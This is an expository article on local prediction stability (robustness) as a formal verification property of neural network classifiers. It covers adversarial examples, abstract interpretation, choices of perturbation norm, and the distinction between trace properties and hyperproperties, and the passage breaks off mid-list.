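# Local prediction stability as a formal verification property of neural networks

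## Neural networks, their behaviours and what it means to verify them

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A trained classifier has local prediction stability at an input if it assigns the same class to every other input within a chosen distance. Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that such a property holds, whereas testing checks only a sample of inputs.

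Image classifiers often lack local prediction stability. In the lecture *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, Caterina Urban (2024) gives the standard example, in which adding a perturbation to an image of a stop sign changes its label from "Stop" to "Max Speed 100". The perturbation can be so faint that a driver would see the same stop sign before and after. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. A 2024 paper by De Palma, Durand and colleagues, quoted in the same lecture, describes them as changes that preserve the input's meaning but cause high-confidence misclassifications.

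Testing can find such a case but cannot rule one out. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 greyscale image can keep its grey level or move one level up or down, there are 3^784 possible images, roughly 10^374, all of which look alike to a person. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, notes that for properties of the form "nothing bad ever happens", one bad run refutes the property, but verifying it by testing requires checking every run.

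Deliberately searching for bad inputs works better than random sampling, but failing to find any proves little. De Palma and colleagues note that networks trained against simple one-step attacks can be highly resistant to them and still be vulnerable to attacks that take several steps. High accuracy on a test set isn't proof either. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, point out that trained models give only probabilistic guarantees tied to their training data, and that safety-critical software must meet a stricter standard.

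### A network as a short program

A feed-forward neural network computes in layers. The first layer holds the input values, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the values before it by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the Rectified Linear Unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, x): it leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Neuron j of layer i therefore has the value

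x_{i,j} = max(0, Σ_k w_{j,k} · x_{i−1,k} + b_{i,j}).

The last layer has one neuron per class and usually omits the ReLU. Its values are the class scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The weights and biases are constants after training, so the trained network is a list of assignments with no loops.

Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, writes out a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two scores. In the names below, the first digit is the layer and the second is the position in that layer.

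```
x10 = max(0, -0.31*x00 + 0.99*x01 - 0.63)
x11 = max(0, -1.25*x00 - 0.64*x01 + 1.88)
x20 = max(0,  0.40*x10 + 1.21*x11)
x21 = max(0,  0.64*x10 + 0.69*x11 - 0.39)
x30 = 0.26*x20 + 0.33*x21 + 0.45    # score of class 0
x31 = 1.42*x20 + 0.40*x21 - 0.45    # score of class 1
return class 0 if x31 < x30, otherwise class 1
```

(The slide's last line compares x31 with the number 30, evidently a misprint for x30.)

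Suppose the input is (1, 0). The first hidden neuron gets −0.31 − 0.63 = −0.94, which ReLU turns into 0. The second gets −1.25 + 1.88 = 0.63 and keeps it. In the next layer x20 is 1.21 × 0.63 = 0.7623 and x21 is 0.69 × 0.63 − 0.39 = 0.0447. The scores come to 0.6629 for class 0 and 0.6503 for class 1, so the prediction is class 0 by a narrow margin. Lowering the first input by one hundredth is enough to reverse it:

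| Value | Input (1, 0) | Input (0.99, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x10 | 0 | 0 |
| x11 | 0.6300 | 0.6425 |
| x20 | 0.7623 | 0.7774 |
| x21 | 0.0447 | 0.0533 |
| x30, score of class 0 | 0.6629 | 0.6697 |
| x31, score of class 1 | 0.6503 | 0.6753 |
| Prediction | class 0 | class 1 |

Both scores rise, but the score of class 1 rises almost four times as much and overtakes that of class 0 once the first input drops below about 0.993. The network is therefore not stable at (1, 0) for any distance of 0.01 or more. A tester who kept the second input at 0 and tried 1.01, 1.1 and 2 for the first would have seen class 0 every time.

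Programs of this size have real uses. In *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow*, Urban (2025) shows one from a collaboration with Airbus that warns of runway overruns. Its six inputs are weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope. It has four hidden layers of three neurons each, and its two output scores stand for landing and going around. An image classifier has the same form but far more lines.

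### Behaviours, semantics and properties

A behaviour, or trace, of a network M is one complete run, consisting of the input, the neuron values in order, and the predicted class. Each column of numbers in the table above is one behaviour. Urban writes t for a behaviour, t₀ for its input and t_ω for its prediction. The semantics of the network, written ⟦M⟧, is the set of all its behaviours.

For ordinary software, this set can be hard to work with, since a program may run forever or return different results on the same input. Training a network is highly non-deterministic, but a trained network of the kind treated here is deterministic and always terminates, as Urban notes. ⟦M⟧ therefore contains exactly one finite behaviour for each possible input. With real numbers as inputs, ⟦M⟧ is infinite even for the seven-line program above, so nobody can list it, but the program text determines it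 completely.

In this framework, a property is the set of all things that have it. The property of being even, for example, is the set of even numbers. Urban's example in the 2024 lecture is the property "being Jun Pang", which is the set whose only member is Jun Pang. Likewise, the property "being neural network M" is the set {⟦M⟧}, where the network's semantics, ⟦M⟧, stands for the network. Saying that M has a property P means that ⟦M⟧ is a member of P, or equivalently that {⟦M⟧} ⊆ P. The second form turns verification into a question of whether one set lies inside another, which can sometimes be settled without knowing the inner set exactly.

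Local prediction stability at an input x is the property consisting of all network semantics in which inputs close to x lead to the same prediction. "Close" usually means that no coordinate differs from that of x by more than some ε.

Developers train networks for tasks that they can't program explicitly, such as recognising stop signs. For the same reason, they can't write a specification that says which of all possible images show a stop sign. Stability avoids this problem because its definition needs only the network, an input x and a distance. However, it is a weaker property than correctness, since a network that misclassifies x and every input within that distance in the same way is still stable at x.

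### Sound and complete methods

Urban and Miné start their account of verification from Rice's theorem, which implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. A tool must therefore rely on some human help, restrict the programs it accepts, or leave some correct programs unproved. Loop-free ReLU networks are a restricted class, and some methods can settle every case for them, but the computation required rises steeply with network size. Much of the field therefore uses faster methods that leave some cases unproved.

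Urban explains the idea with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35. To avoid adding cents, a shopper with, say, €15 rounds each price up to a whole euro and gets 3 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 16. That is over budget, so the shopper can't conclude that €15 is enough, even though the exact bill is €14.20.

Rounding up is an *over-approximation*. It replaces the true bill with a figure that is easier to compute and never lower. The method is *sound*, meaning that whenever the rounded total fits the budget, the true total does too. It isn't *complete*, because it sometimes fails to prove that a bill fits the budget when it does. Each such failure is a *false alarm*. Rounding to the nearest euro would be unsound, since it gives 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14, and a shopper with exactly €14 would be 20 cents short.

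A sound method can become more precise by doing more work. If the shopper rounds each price up to the next half euro, the sum is 2.50 + 3 + 4 + 5.50 = 15, which proves that the total is within budget. Only exact addition is both sound and complete, so this finer rounding would also raise a false alarm for some budgets, such as €14.50.

For a network, the set of real behaviours corresponds to the true bill. An over-approximation is a larger set that contains every real behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones, in a form that a computer can handle. A common way to build one is to record only a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. The resulting interval is the simplest of the shapes known as abstract domains. Suppose a neuron can take only the values 3 and 5. The interval [3, 5] also contains 4, so an analysis that keeps only the interval cannot prove that the neuron never takes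 the value 4. If every behaviour in the larger set satisfies the requirement, then every real one does too, and the proof is complete. A violation found in the larger set may be a real behaviour or a by-product of the approximation.

This is why Urban's habilitation text describes the possible results of such an analysis as "yes" and "unknown". A warning does not show that the network is unstable. Complete tools can also give a counterexample. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* notes that verification tools for networks typically return one when a query does not hold. Here it would be a nearby input with a different class, as in the pair (1, 0) and (0.99, 0).

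Soundness also depends on the semantics the analysis assumes. Urban and Miné caution that even complete tools typically guarantee their results for exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

### Where the subject comes from

The bill illustrates abstract interpretation, a general theory for approximating the semantics of programs, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. It was used on conventional software for decades before anyone tried it on neural networks. Astrée, an analyser built on the theory, checks C programs in avionics for run-time errors, and Urban and Miné report that it scales to a few million lines with very few false alarms. According to Urban's lectures, the first system to use abstract interpretation to verify neural networks was AI2, which Gehr, Mirman and colleagues presented in 2018.

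The demand for guarantees about neural networks predates these methods. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly complained of a "complete absence of analytical certification methods", which confined the networks to advisory roles in safety-critical systems. They proposed a top goal, that the network be acceptably safe for its function, with four subgoals. The network should compute the intended function (G2), behave predictably and repeatably (G3), tolerate faults in its inputs (G4) and produce no hazardous outputs (G5). Urban and Miné read most later verification work as serving G4 and G5, and paraphrase G4 as robustness to input disturbances.

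Local stability derives only loosely from Kurd and Kelly's 2003 paper. They define a fault as an input outside the specified input set, whereas local stability concerns slightly altered versions of legitimate inputs. They also treat G4 as optional, depending on the application. Urban's slides cite G3 and G4 where the review cites G4 and G5, but Kurd and Kelly explain G3 in terms of a network that keeps learning and must not lose what it has already learnt. It seems that Kurd and Kelly asked for analytical safety arguments in general, and that local stability is a narrower property which later researchers could state exactly.

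The name "local prediction stability" comes from Urban's lectures of 2024 and 2025. Most papers, including the 2021 review, call the same property "local robustness". The review explains it as the absence of any adversarial example in a neighbourhood of a given input. The international standard, ISO/IEC (2023), uses the plural "robustness properties". Urban's longer name distinguishes the property from two others that her lectures also cover, the stability of a network's explanations and a global form of stability that is not tied to one input.

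## Which perturbed inputs count

Local stability depends on which perturbed inputs count, so anyone who states the property has to choose a set of them. The usual way is to pick a distance δ and a radius ε. Urban then defines the perturbation set P(x) as every input within that distance of x:

P(x) = {x′ : δ(x, x′) ≤ ε}.

Mathematicians call such a set a ball, though it isn't round under most of the distances below. The choice of distance matters because a network can be stable under one distance and unstable under another with the same ε.

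### Four distances

Four measures of the change from x to x′ are common:

- The L-infinity (L∞) distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, max_i |x_i − x′_i|.
- The L1 distance is the sum of the changes, Σ_i |x_i − x′_i|.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)²).
- The L0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ, however large each change is.

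For a network with two inputs, the L∞ ball of radius ε = 0.1 around x = (1, 0) is a square with sides of length 0.2, parallel to the axes. The L2 ball is a disc of radius 0.1, which touches the square at the middle of each side. The L1 ball is a diamond with its corners at those four points. The diamond lies inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so a network that is stable on the L∞ ball is also stable on the L1 and L2 balls of the same radius, but the converse does not hold.

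The radius of an L0 ball is the number of coordinates that may change. In two dimensions, the ball of radius 1 is a cross made of the horizontal and vertical lines through x, and the ball of radius 2 is the whole plane.

The ball's shape affects which values the network can compute. In the seven-line example network, the first hidden neuron receives −0.31·x00 + 0.99·x01 − 0.63, which comes to −0.94 at (1, 0). The table shows how far this sum can rise within each ball. The last row assumes both inputs stay between 0 and 1.

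| Ball around (1, 0) | Shape | Largest rise in the sum | Change that causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.1 | square | 0.130 | both inputs move by 0.1 |
| L2, ε = 0.1 | disc | 0.104 | both move, the second about three times as far |
| L1, ε = 0.1 | diamond | 0.099 | only the second moves, by 0.1 |
| L0, one coordinate | cross | 0.990 | the second goes from 0 to 1 |

The sum stays negative on the square, the disc and the diamond, so the ReLU keeps the neuron at 0, but on the cross the sum can reach 0.05, which switches the neuron on.

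### Why the L∞ ball is the usual choice

An input x′ belongs to the L∞ ball exactly when every coordinate x′_i lies between x_i − ε and x_i + ε. No condition links one coordinate to another, so the ball is a box, which interval analysis needs as its starting point.

An interval analysis of an L2 ball has to start from the surrounding box, so an interval proof for the L2 ball is in effect a proof for the L∞ ball of the same radius. The box includes corners that lie outside the L2 ball. These corners make up 21% of the box with two inputs and nearly all of it with 784, where the L2 ball fills only about 10^−889 of the box's volume.

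The box, or L∞ ball, also suits methods that use linear inequalities. Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that these inequalities can describe L1 and L∞ balls but not L2 balls, which affects how hard it is to decide stability. For 784 pixels, the L∞ ball takes only 1,568 inequalities, two per pixel.

### How large these balls are

The same ε allows very different amounts of change under different norms. At a corner of an L∞ ball of radius ε, all n coordinates have moved by ε, so the L2 distance from x is ε√n. For ε = 0.1 and 784 pixels, this distance is 2.8. An L2 ball of radius 0.1 only allows one pixel to change by 0.1, or all 784 to change by about 0.0036 each, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels.

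Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use the customary bound of 8/255 on the change in each value. In 8-bit colour, a value at least eight levels from both ends of the scale then has 17 options, including no change. If every value in an image meets this condition, the ball contains 17^3072 versions of the image, or about 10^3780.

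The inequality sign also affects which inputs count. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) defines the ball with "<", while Urban uses "≤". Read literally, the strict inequality would leave 15 options per value at a radius of 8/255.

### Changes to a few pixels

An L0 ball suits cases where only a few pixels change, because they are dead or because an attacker can alter only a handful. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for this case. Its perturbation set contains every image that differs from x in at most a given number of pixels, where each changed pixel may take any value from 0 to 1.

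There are about 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose five pixels out of 784. Each chosen pixel can change to any of 255 other grey levels, which gives roughly 2.6 × 10^24 images. This number is far smaller than the L∞ counts, but an L∞ proof doesn't cover these images unless ε is close to 1, because a single pixel can go from black to white.

The set is also not a box, so bounding a weighted sum of pixels over it means finding the most each pixel could contribute and adding up only the largest contributions, as many as the budget allows. When the resulting bounds are too loose, FocusBranch divides the ball according to which pixels change and tries again on each part. It passes the cases it can't divide further to an exact solver.

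Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, most of them trained on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their success rates exclude images for which an attack had already found a change that altered the prediction. Of the remaining cases, FocusBranch proved 99.8% stable when three pixels could change and 86.6% when five could. One network classified all 100 test images correctly. When six pixels could change, attacks altered its prediction on 54 of them, and FocusBranch proved 29 of the other 46 stable.

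Each pixel in a colour image has three input values. Deng and colleagues count pixels, so three changed pixels can mean nine changed values. The attack they used on the greyscale images counts single values, so they did not use it on their CIFAR-10 network.

### Scale, valid range and rounding

Interpreting a value of ε requires knowing the scale of the inputs. A radius of 8/255 for values between 0 and 1 equals a radius of 8 on the 8-bit scale from 0 to 255. Many developers also standardise the data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation s. A radius of ε after that step equals a radius of ε·s before it.

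Which images fall within an L∞ radius can depend on whether the radius applies before or after the data are normalised. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) normalised their data and then tried to prove stability for L∞ radii of 0.006 to 0.008 on MNIST, and of 0.0003 to 0.0009 on images of the surface of Mars. If the radius applies to pixels between 0 and 1, then 0.007 is 1.8 grey levels. If it applies after the customary standardisation of MNIST, where the standard deviation is about 0.31, then 0.007 is roughly half a level, and the only 8-bit image in the ball is the original input x. The largest Mars radius is less than a quarter of a level even on the scale from 0 to 1.

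A specification must also state the valid range of input values. A black pixel has the value 0, so with ε = 0.1 its interval would run from −0.1 to 0.1, but brightness can't be negative. Clipping reduces the interval to [0, 0.1]. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) define adversarial changes to exclude any that leave the input domain, because the classifier isn't required to label the result. In an example from Urban's lecture, the perturbation set of the input (0.5, 0.75) is the whole unit square, which is what remains after clipping any L∞ ball around that input with a radius of at least 0.75.

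Finally, the set may contain all real values or only those an 8-bit file can store. Clipping and rounding can each determine whether the example network counts as stable. Suppose its two inputs are brightness values between 0 and 1, x is again (1, 0), and the distance is L∞.

| Inputs that count | ε = 0.006 | ε = 0.0075 |
|---|---|---|
| All real values | unstable | unstable |
| Real values from 0 to 1 | stable | unstable |
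| 8-bit values only | stable | stable |

At ε = 0.006, the ball contains (0.994, −0.006), where class 1 scores 0.673 and class 0 scores 0.669. Clipping removes this input because it has a negative brightness, and the network assigns class 0 to every input that remains. At ε = 0.0075, the ball also contains (0.9925, 0), a valid pair of real numbers that the network assigns to class 1. But 8-bit values are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039, so each value can change by at most one step. The network assigns class 0 to all four 8-bit inputs in the ball.

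A verifier that ignores clipping and rounding is still sound because it covers a superset of the inputs that count, but its counterexamples may be inputs that can't occur.

### Brightness, rotation and other structured changes

A passing cloud may darken every pixel in a photograph by much more than 8/255. But the pixels do not change independently, so a ball large enough to contain the darker photograph also contains a vast number of images that no cloud could produce.

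Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, describe such changes with a few parameters. For a brightness shift b and a contrast change c, each pixel x_i becomes

x′_i = min(max((1 + c)·x_i + b, 0), 1).

The minimum and maximum clip the result to the valid range. Two ReLUs give the same value, as ReLU((1 + c)·x_i + b) − ReLU((1 + c)·x_i + b − 1), so the change to the image becomes an extra layer in front of the network. The enlarged network has b and c as its only inputs, and the original pixel values are constants. An ordinary verifier can then work on a small box of values for b and c. The usual ball is the special case with one parameter for each pixel.

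Urban uses the same encoding in the part of her lecture about the stability of explanations. Her example image has four pixels with the values 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0.75, and a single input β darkens them all. At β = 0.25 they become 0, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. As β runs from 0 to 0.25, the image moves along a line segment in four-dimensional space. The smallest box around that segment also contains images in which one pixel darkens and the others stay the same.

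Mohapatra and colleagues measured how much using the box reduces the range of changes for which stability can be proved. They varied the lightness of images given to a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When they gave each pixel its own interval, they could prove stability for lightness changes of up to 0.001 on average. The extra layer raised this to 0.047, and splitting the lightness range into smaller pieces raised it to 0.244. A search for failures found them at 0.263 on average, so the proofs came close to the true limit.

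Rotation is harder because pixel values depend on the angle in a very non-linear way. For one MNIST network, Mohapatra and colleagues could prove stability up to only 0.6 degrees when they treated the range of angles as a whole. When they split the range into many small pieces, they reached 46 degrees, compared with 51 for the search. Part of the difficulty is that these methods also cover mixtures of the rotated images, some of which can belong to another class. Shifting an image by whole pixels, or covering part of it with a square patch, gives only finitely many versions, so Mohapatra and colleagues checked them all.

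Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) later made the splitting more efficient in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* by using the results of earlier steps to predict how large the next piece should be. With a 90-minute limit, their tool verified 96% of the largest provable ranges of brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, compared with 73% for earlier splitting methods.

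### When a small change alters the right answer

The main objection to perturbation balls is that they may contain inputs with a different correct class. Suppose a network classifies x correctly and P(x) contains an x′ that belongs to another class. If the network is stable at x, it must misclassify x′.

For a large enough ε, a network can be stable at every image only if it puts them all in one class. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so at ε = 0.5 the L∞ ball around every image contains the same uniformly grey image. Stability would then require every image to have the same class as the grey one.

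In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested whether people see a new class at smaller radii. Their program started from an MNIST digit, looked for a similar image of a different digit, aligned the two with small shifts and rotations, and made the original as much like the other as the bound allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

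| Alteration | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| L0, automated | 55% |

The successful L0 alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. People agreed unanimously on the labels of 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no L∞ change of up to 0.4 could move the prediction away from the correct class. On the 100 automated alterations at that radius, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made alterations, it agreed with them 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. The fault lies in the perturbation set, which included images whose correct class had changed.

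A radius of 0.4 is extreme, since it lets a black pixel rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white one fall from 1 to 0.6. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand such large changes. The radii for photographs are much smaller, but there is evidence of the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 network within the usual bound of 8/255 and showed people images that had fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. The human study was small, and an attack picks out unusually bad images, but a stability proof has to cover those images too.

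Reducing ε removes these cases but also excludes harmless changes. Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate this with four alterations of a photograph of a rose hip, each with an L∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a change in saturation left the rose hip recognisable, while the fourth alteration produced an image of another class. Because all four are the same size, any L∞ ball around the original photograph that includes the first three also includes the fourth.

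A better distance would help, but building a perfect one is not feasible in practice. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Under a perfect distance, every input would be closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another, so one could classify any new input without error by copying the label of the nearest known example.

Muthukumar and colleagues propose an approximation that measures how far a change moves an input in any direction leading towards a training example of another class, relative to the distance at which the class would change. Under this measure, blur can count as small even when it changes many pixels a lot. The resulting sets of allowed changes are convex, which makes them convenient for attack algorithms, but they depend on which training examples are available.

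### Justifying the choice of ε

Defenders of norm balls can reply that ε is part of the specification, that a stability proof doesn't establish what people see, and that whoever chooses the radius has to show that it fits the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the norm ball as a model of what an attacker may do, not as a complete theory of visual similarity. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) presents a bound on size as a compromise in which people don't have to label every altered image but a few labels are wrong. When a proof covers infinitely many inputs, people can't label them all.

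The reply is sound, but researchers often don't supply the justification. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that, as far as its authors know, researchers have chosen perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset. It proposes choosing the ε at which attacks remove a set fraction of a classifier's accuracy. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 45% under attack, that fraction is one half. This makes tests comparable in difficulty, but it doesn't show that the altered inputs keep their true class.

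Another option is to report results for more than one radius. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for medical images and repeats the main comparison at 8/255, the radius common for photographs. Its overall findings held, though the networks trained to be robust at the larger radius were slightly less accurate.

Choosing ε carefully does not resolve every problem that Tramèr and colleagues raise. They found that even networks trained to withstand L∞ changes below 0.1 missed more real changes of class than an ordinary network did. This is a side effect of training for stability, so it is not an objection to proving the stability of a network that already exists.

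A particular ε is easiest to justify when it comes from measurement. The inputs of the Airbus runway network include weight, temperature and wind, which have different units, so a single ε for all of them would make little sense. An engineer could instead give each input an interval as wide as its sensor's error. The resulting set is still a box, so interval methods handle it just as easily, and it contains every state of the aircraft that is consistent with the readings. Landing may be correct in some of those states and going around in others, in which case a network that is right about all of them can't be stable across the box.

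## Stability as a property of a network's set of behaviours

P(x) defines which inputs count as perturbed versions of x, but not which class the network must assign to all of them. That class could be the one the network assigns to x, or one specified in advance. Urban's lectures contain both versions, in three formulas that she wrote within about a year.

### Three formulas

As before, t is a behaviour, t₀ is its input and t_ω is its predicted class. T is any set of behaviours, such as the semantics ⟦M⟧ of a network M.

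In July 2024, Urban defined a set T as stable at x if

for all t, t′ ∈ T: t₀ = x and t′₀ ∈ P(x) ⇒ t_ω = t′_ω.

Stability requires that any run starting at x and any run starting in P(x) end in the same class. The property is the set of all network semantics that meet this condition.

In January 2025, Urban used a shorter condition. (The title slide has the date January 2024, evidently a slip, since the course belongs to the academic year 2024–2025.)

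for all t ∈ T: t₀ ∈ P(x) ⇒ t_ω = T(x)

She explains T(x) as the "classification of x in T". The formula refers to only one run, but it still compares two, because finding T(x) means looking in T for the run that starts at x and reading off its class.

In summer 2025, Urban defined a set of single behaviours instead:

{t : t₀ ∈ P(x) ⇒ t_ω = C(x)}.

A network has the stability property if all its behaviours belong to the set. Urban describes C(x) only as the "classification of x", without saying who or what classifies it. If C(x) is the prediction of the network under study, the set differs between networks, so it isn't a single property that different networks can share. If C(x) is a constant class c, the same set applies to every network.

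The formulas of July 2024 and January 2025 express *own-class stability*, in which every input in P(x) gets the class that M gives to x. The summer 2025 formula, with C(x) held constant, expresses *fixed-class stability*, in which every input in P(x) gets the class c. The table applies all three formulas to four sets of behaviours for a two-class problem.

| Runs in T that start in P(x) | July 2024 | January 2025 | Summer 2025, C(x) = 0 |
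|---|---|---|---|
| One per input, all ending in class 0 | stable | stable | stable |
| One per input, all ending in class 1 | stable | stable | not stable |
| Several from x, ending in different classes | not stable | T(x) undefined | not stable |
| None from x, others ending in both classes | stable | T(x) undefined | not stable |

The second row separates own-class from fixed-class stability. The last two rows can't arise from the semantics of a deterministic network that always terminates, because such a network has exactly one run from each input. They can arise in other sets of behaviours, including the over-approximations that verifiers compute.

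### Trace properties and hyperproperties

The difference between the two kinds of stability is an instance of a distinction from computer security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *trace property* as a set A of behaviours. A system whose set of behaviours is T has the property if T ⊆ A, so one can check each behaviour separately. The paper's example is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A run that does so breaks the rule, whatever happens in the other runs.

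A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of behaviours, and a system has it if the set T of all the system's behaviours is a member. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Nobody can tell from one slow run whether the system exceeds the limit, because enough fast runs could keep the mean within it.

Every trace property A has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of A. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) illustrates this with A = {t₁, t₂, t₃}. A program whose behaviours are {t₂, t₃} has the property, but one whose behaviours are {t₁, t₄} does not, because t₄ is not in A. Some hyperproperties, such as a limit on mean response time, have no equivalent trace property.

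Fixed-class stability is a trace property. Its set of allowed behaviours is

A_c = {t : t₀ ∈ P(x) ⇒ t_ω = c},

and M is fixed-class stable for c if ⟦M⟧ ⊆ A_c. For the seven-line example network with x = (1, 0), c = 0 and ε = 0.01, the run from (0.99, 0) is outside A_0 because it ends in class 1. That run alone refutes fixed-class stability for class 0.

Own-class stability is not a trace property. Suppose there were a set A such that a network is own-class stable at x exactly when all its behaviours lie in A. We can build a second network of the same shape as the example network, with every weight set to zero and each bias set to its neuron's value in the example network's run from (0.99, 0). The second network computes these values for every input, so it always predicts class 1 and is stable. All its behaviours must therefore lie in A, and one of them is the example network's run from (0.99,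 0).

The same construction works for every other run of the example network, so A would contain all of them. The example network would then count as stable at (1, 0) for ε = 0.01, which is false. You can't detect the instability by looking at its runs one at a time, because each could have come from a stable network.

Clarkson and Schneider discuss observational determinism, a security policy with a similar structure. If two runs look the same at the start to a user without access to secrets, they must continue to look the same to that user. A violation is therefore a pair of runs. Clarkson and Schneider use the term *k-safety* for hyperproperties where k runs are always enough to show a violation and no further runs can undo it. In these terms, own-class stability is 2-safety, while fixed-class stability is 1-safety, or ordinary safety.

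They also prove that one can check any k-safety hyperproperty as an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. For own-class stability, this would mean giving x to one copy of the network and x′ to the other, then comparing the two classes. Because x is fixed, the first copy always computes the same scores, so one can run it once, record the class and discard the copy.

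### Replacing the network's own class with a fixed one

Let M be a deterministic network, and let c be the class it predicts when run once on x. M is own-class stable at x if M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in P(x), and fixed-class stable for c at x if M(x′) = c for every such x′. Since M(x) = c, the two conditions are equivalent.

Boetius and Leue (2023) use the same reasoning in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*. A local property fixes x, so the required class is known, and running the network once on x′ shows whether x′ is a counterexample. The worked example in Urban's summer lecture likewise computes the scores at x before bounding those of the other inputs.

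This explains an apparent disagreement about terms. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists robustness among the requirements that one can't judge from individual runs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) calls local robustness a traditional safety property, even though its definition requires two inputs to have the same class. Finkbeiner's remark is about robustness in general and fits own-class stability when defined for all networks, while the "safety property" label fits a particular network once c is known.

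The replacement depends on several conditions:

- **M is deterministic.** Suppose M adds random noise to its input and sometimes gives x a different class. Then "the class that M gives to x" has no definite meaning, and neither does T(x) in the January 2025 formula. The July 2024 formula still works. Since x lies in P(x), any two runs from x must agree, so this M is not stable. A proof that M is stable must cover every possible run, and a proof for the network with its noise switched off would not.
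- **M terminates on x.** Without a run from x there is no c, and the July 2024 formula holds trivially because there is nothing to compare. Loop-free networks always meet this condition.
- **x lies in P(x).** If c comes from running M on x, the substitution works without this condition. But if someone names a class d without running M, a proof that every input in P(x) gets class d shows own-class stability only if x is one of those inputs.
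- **Someone can work out c.** The equivalence holds mathematically even if nobody knows c, but a verifier that starts by running M on x needs its value.

A perturbation set may leave out x, although a ball centred on x always contains it. For example, a specification might cover only images that are 10% to 20% darker than x. For the example network, let x = (1, 0) and let P(x) be the set of inputs (a, 0) with a between 0.98 and 0.99. The network gives class 1 to all of these inputs and class 0 to x, so it is fixed-class stable for class 1 but not own-class stable.

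### When the class at x is hard to compute

Wurm treats the two kinds of stability as separate decision problems. *Classification robustness* is the problem of deciding, given a network, an input x, a radius and a class j, whether the network assigns class j to every input in the ball of that radius around x. *Arbitrary classification robustness* omits j and is the problem of deciding whether the network assigns the same class to every input in the ball. If each input has exactly one predicted class, the shared class must be the network's prediction at x, because x is in the ball, so arbitrary classification robustness is own-class stability.

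The obvious way to get from one problem to the other is to compute the class at x and use it as j. This works for a ReLU network with rational weights and a rational input, because arithmetic with fractions gives the scores exactly. Wurm points out that it can fail for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The scores may not be rational or even algebraic, and it might be impossible to determine which is largest. Computing enough digits will eventually reveal any difference between two scores, but no finite number of digits can prove that they are equal.

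For activation functions similar to the exponential, Wurm warns that the problem might be as hard as Tarski's exponential function problem, the open question of whether an algorithm exists that can decide statements about real numbers that involve exponentials.

A verifier can avoid computing the class at x by testing every class in turn. With ten classes, it runs ten fixed-class tests, and the network is own-class stable if any test succeeds. Wurm uses this to reduce the arbitrary version to the fixed-class version. The tests may still be hard to carry out for such activation functions.

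The reduction in the other direction is less obvious. Suppose a tool can only decide whether some class holds throughout the ball, and the question is whether class j does. For ReLU networks, Wurm adds layers that compute a number g, which is zero where no score exceeds that of j and positive elsewhere, up to a maximum of 1. The new network has three outputs:

- The first is always 0.
- The second is g minus a penalty that grows as the first coordinate rises above its value at x.
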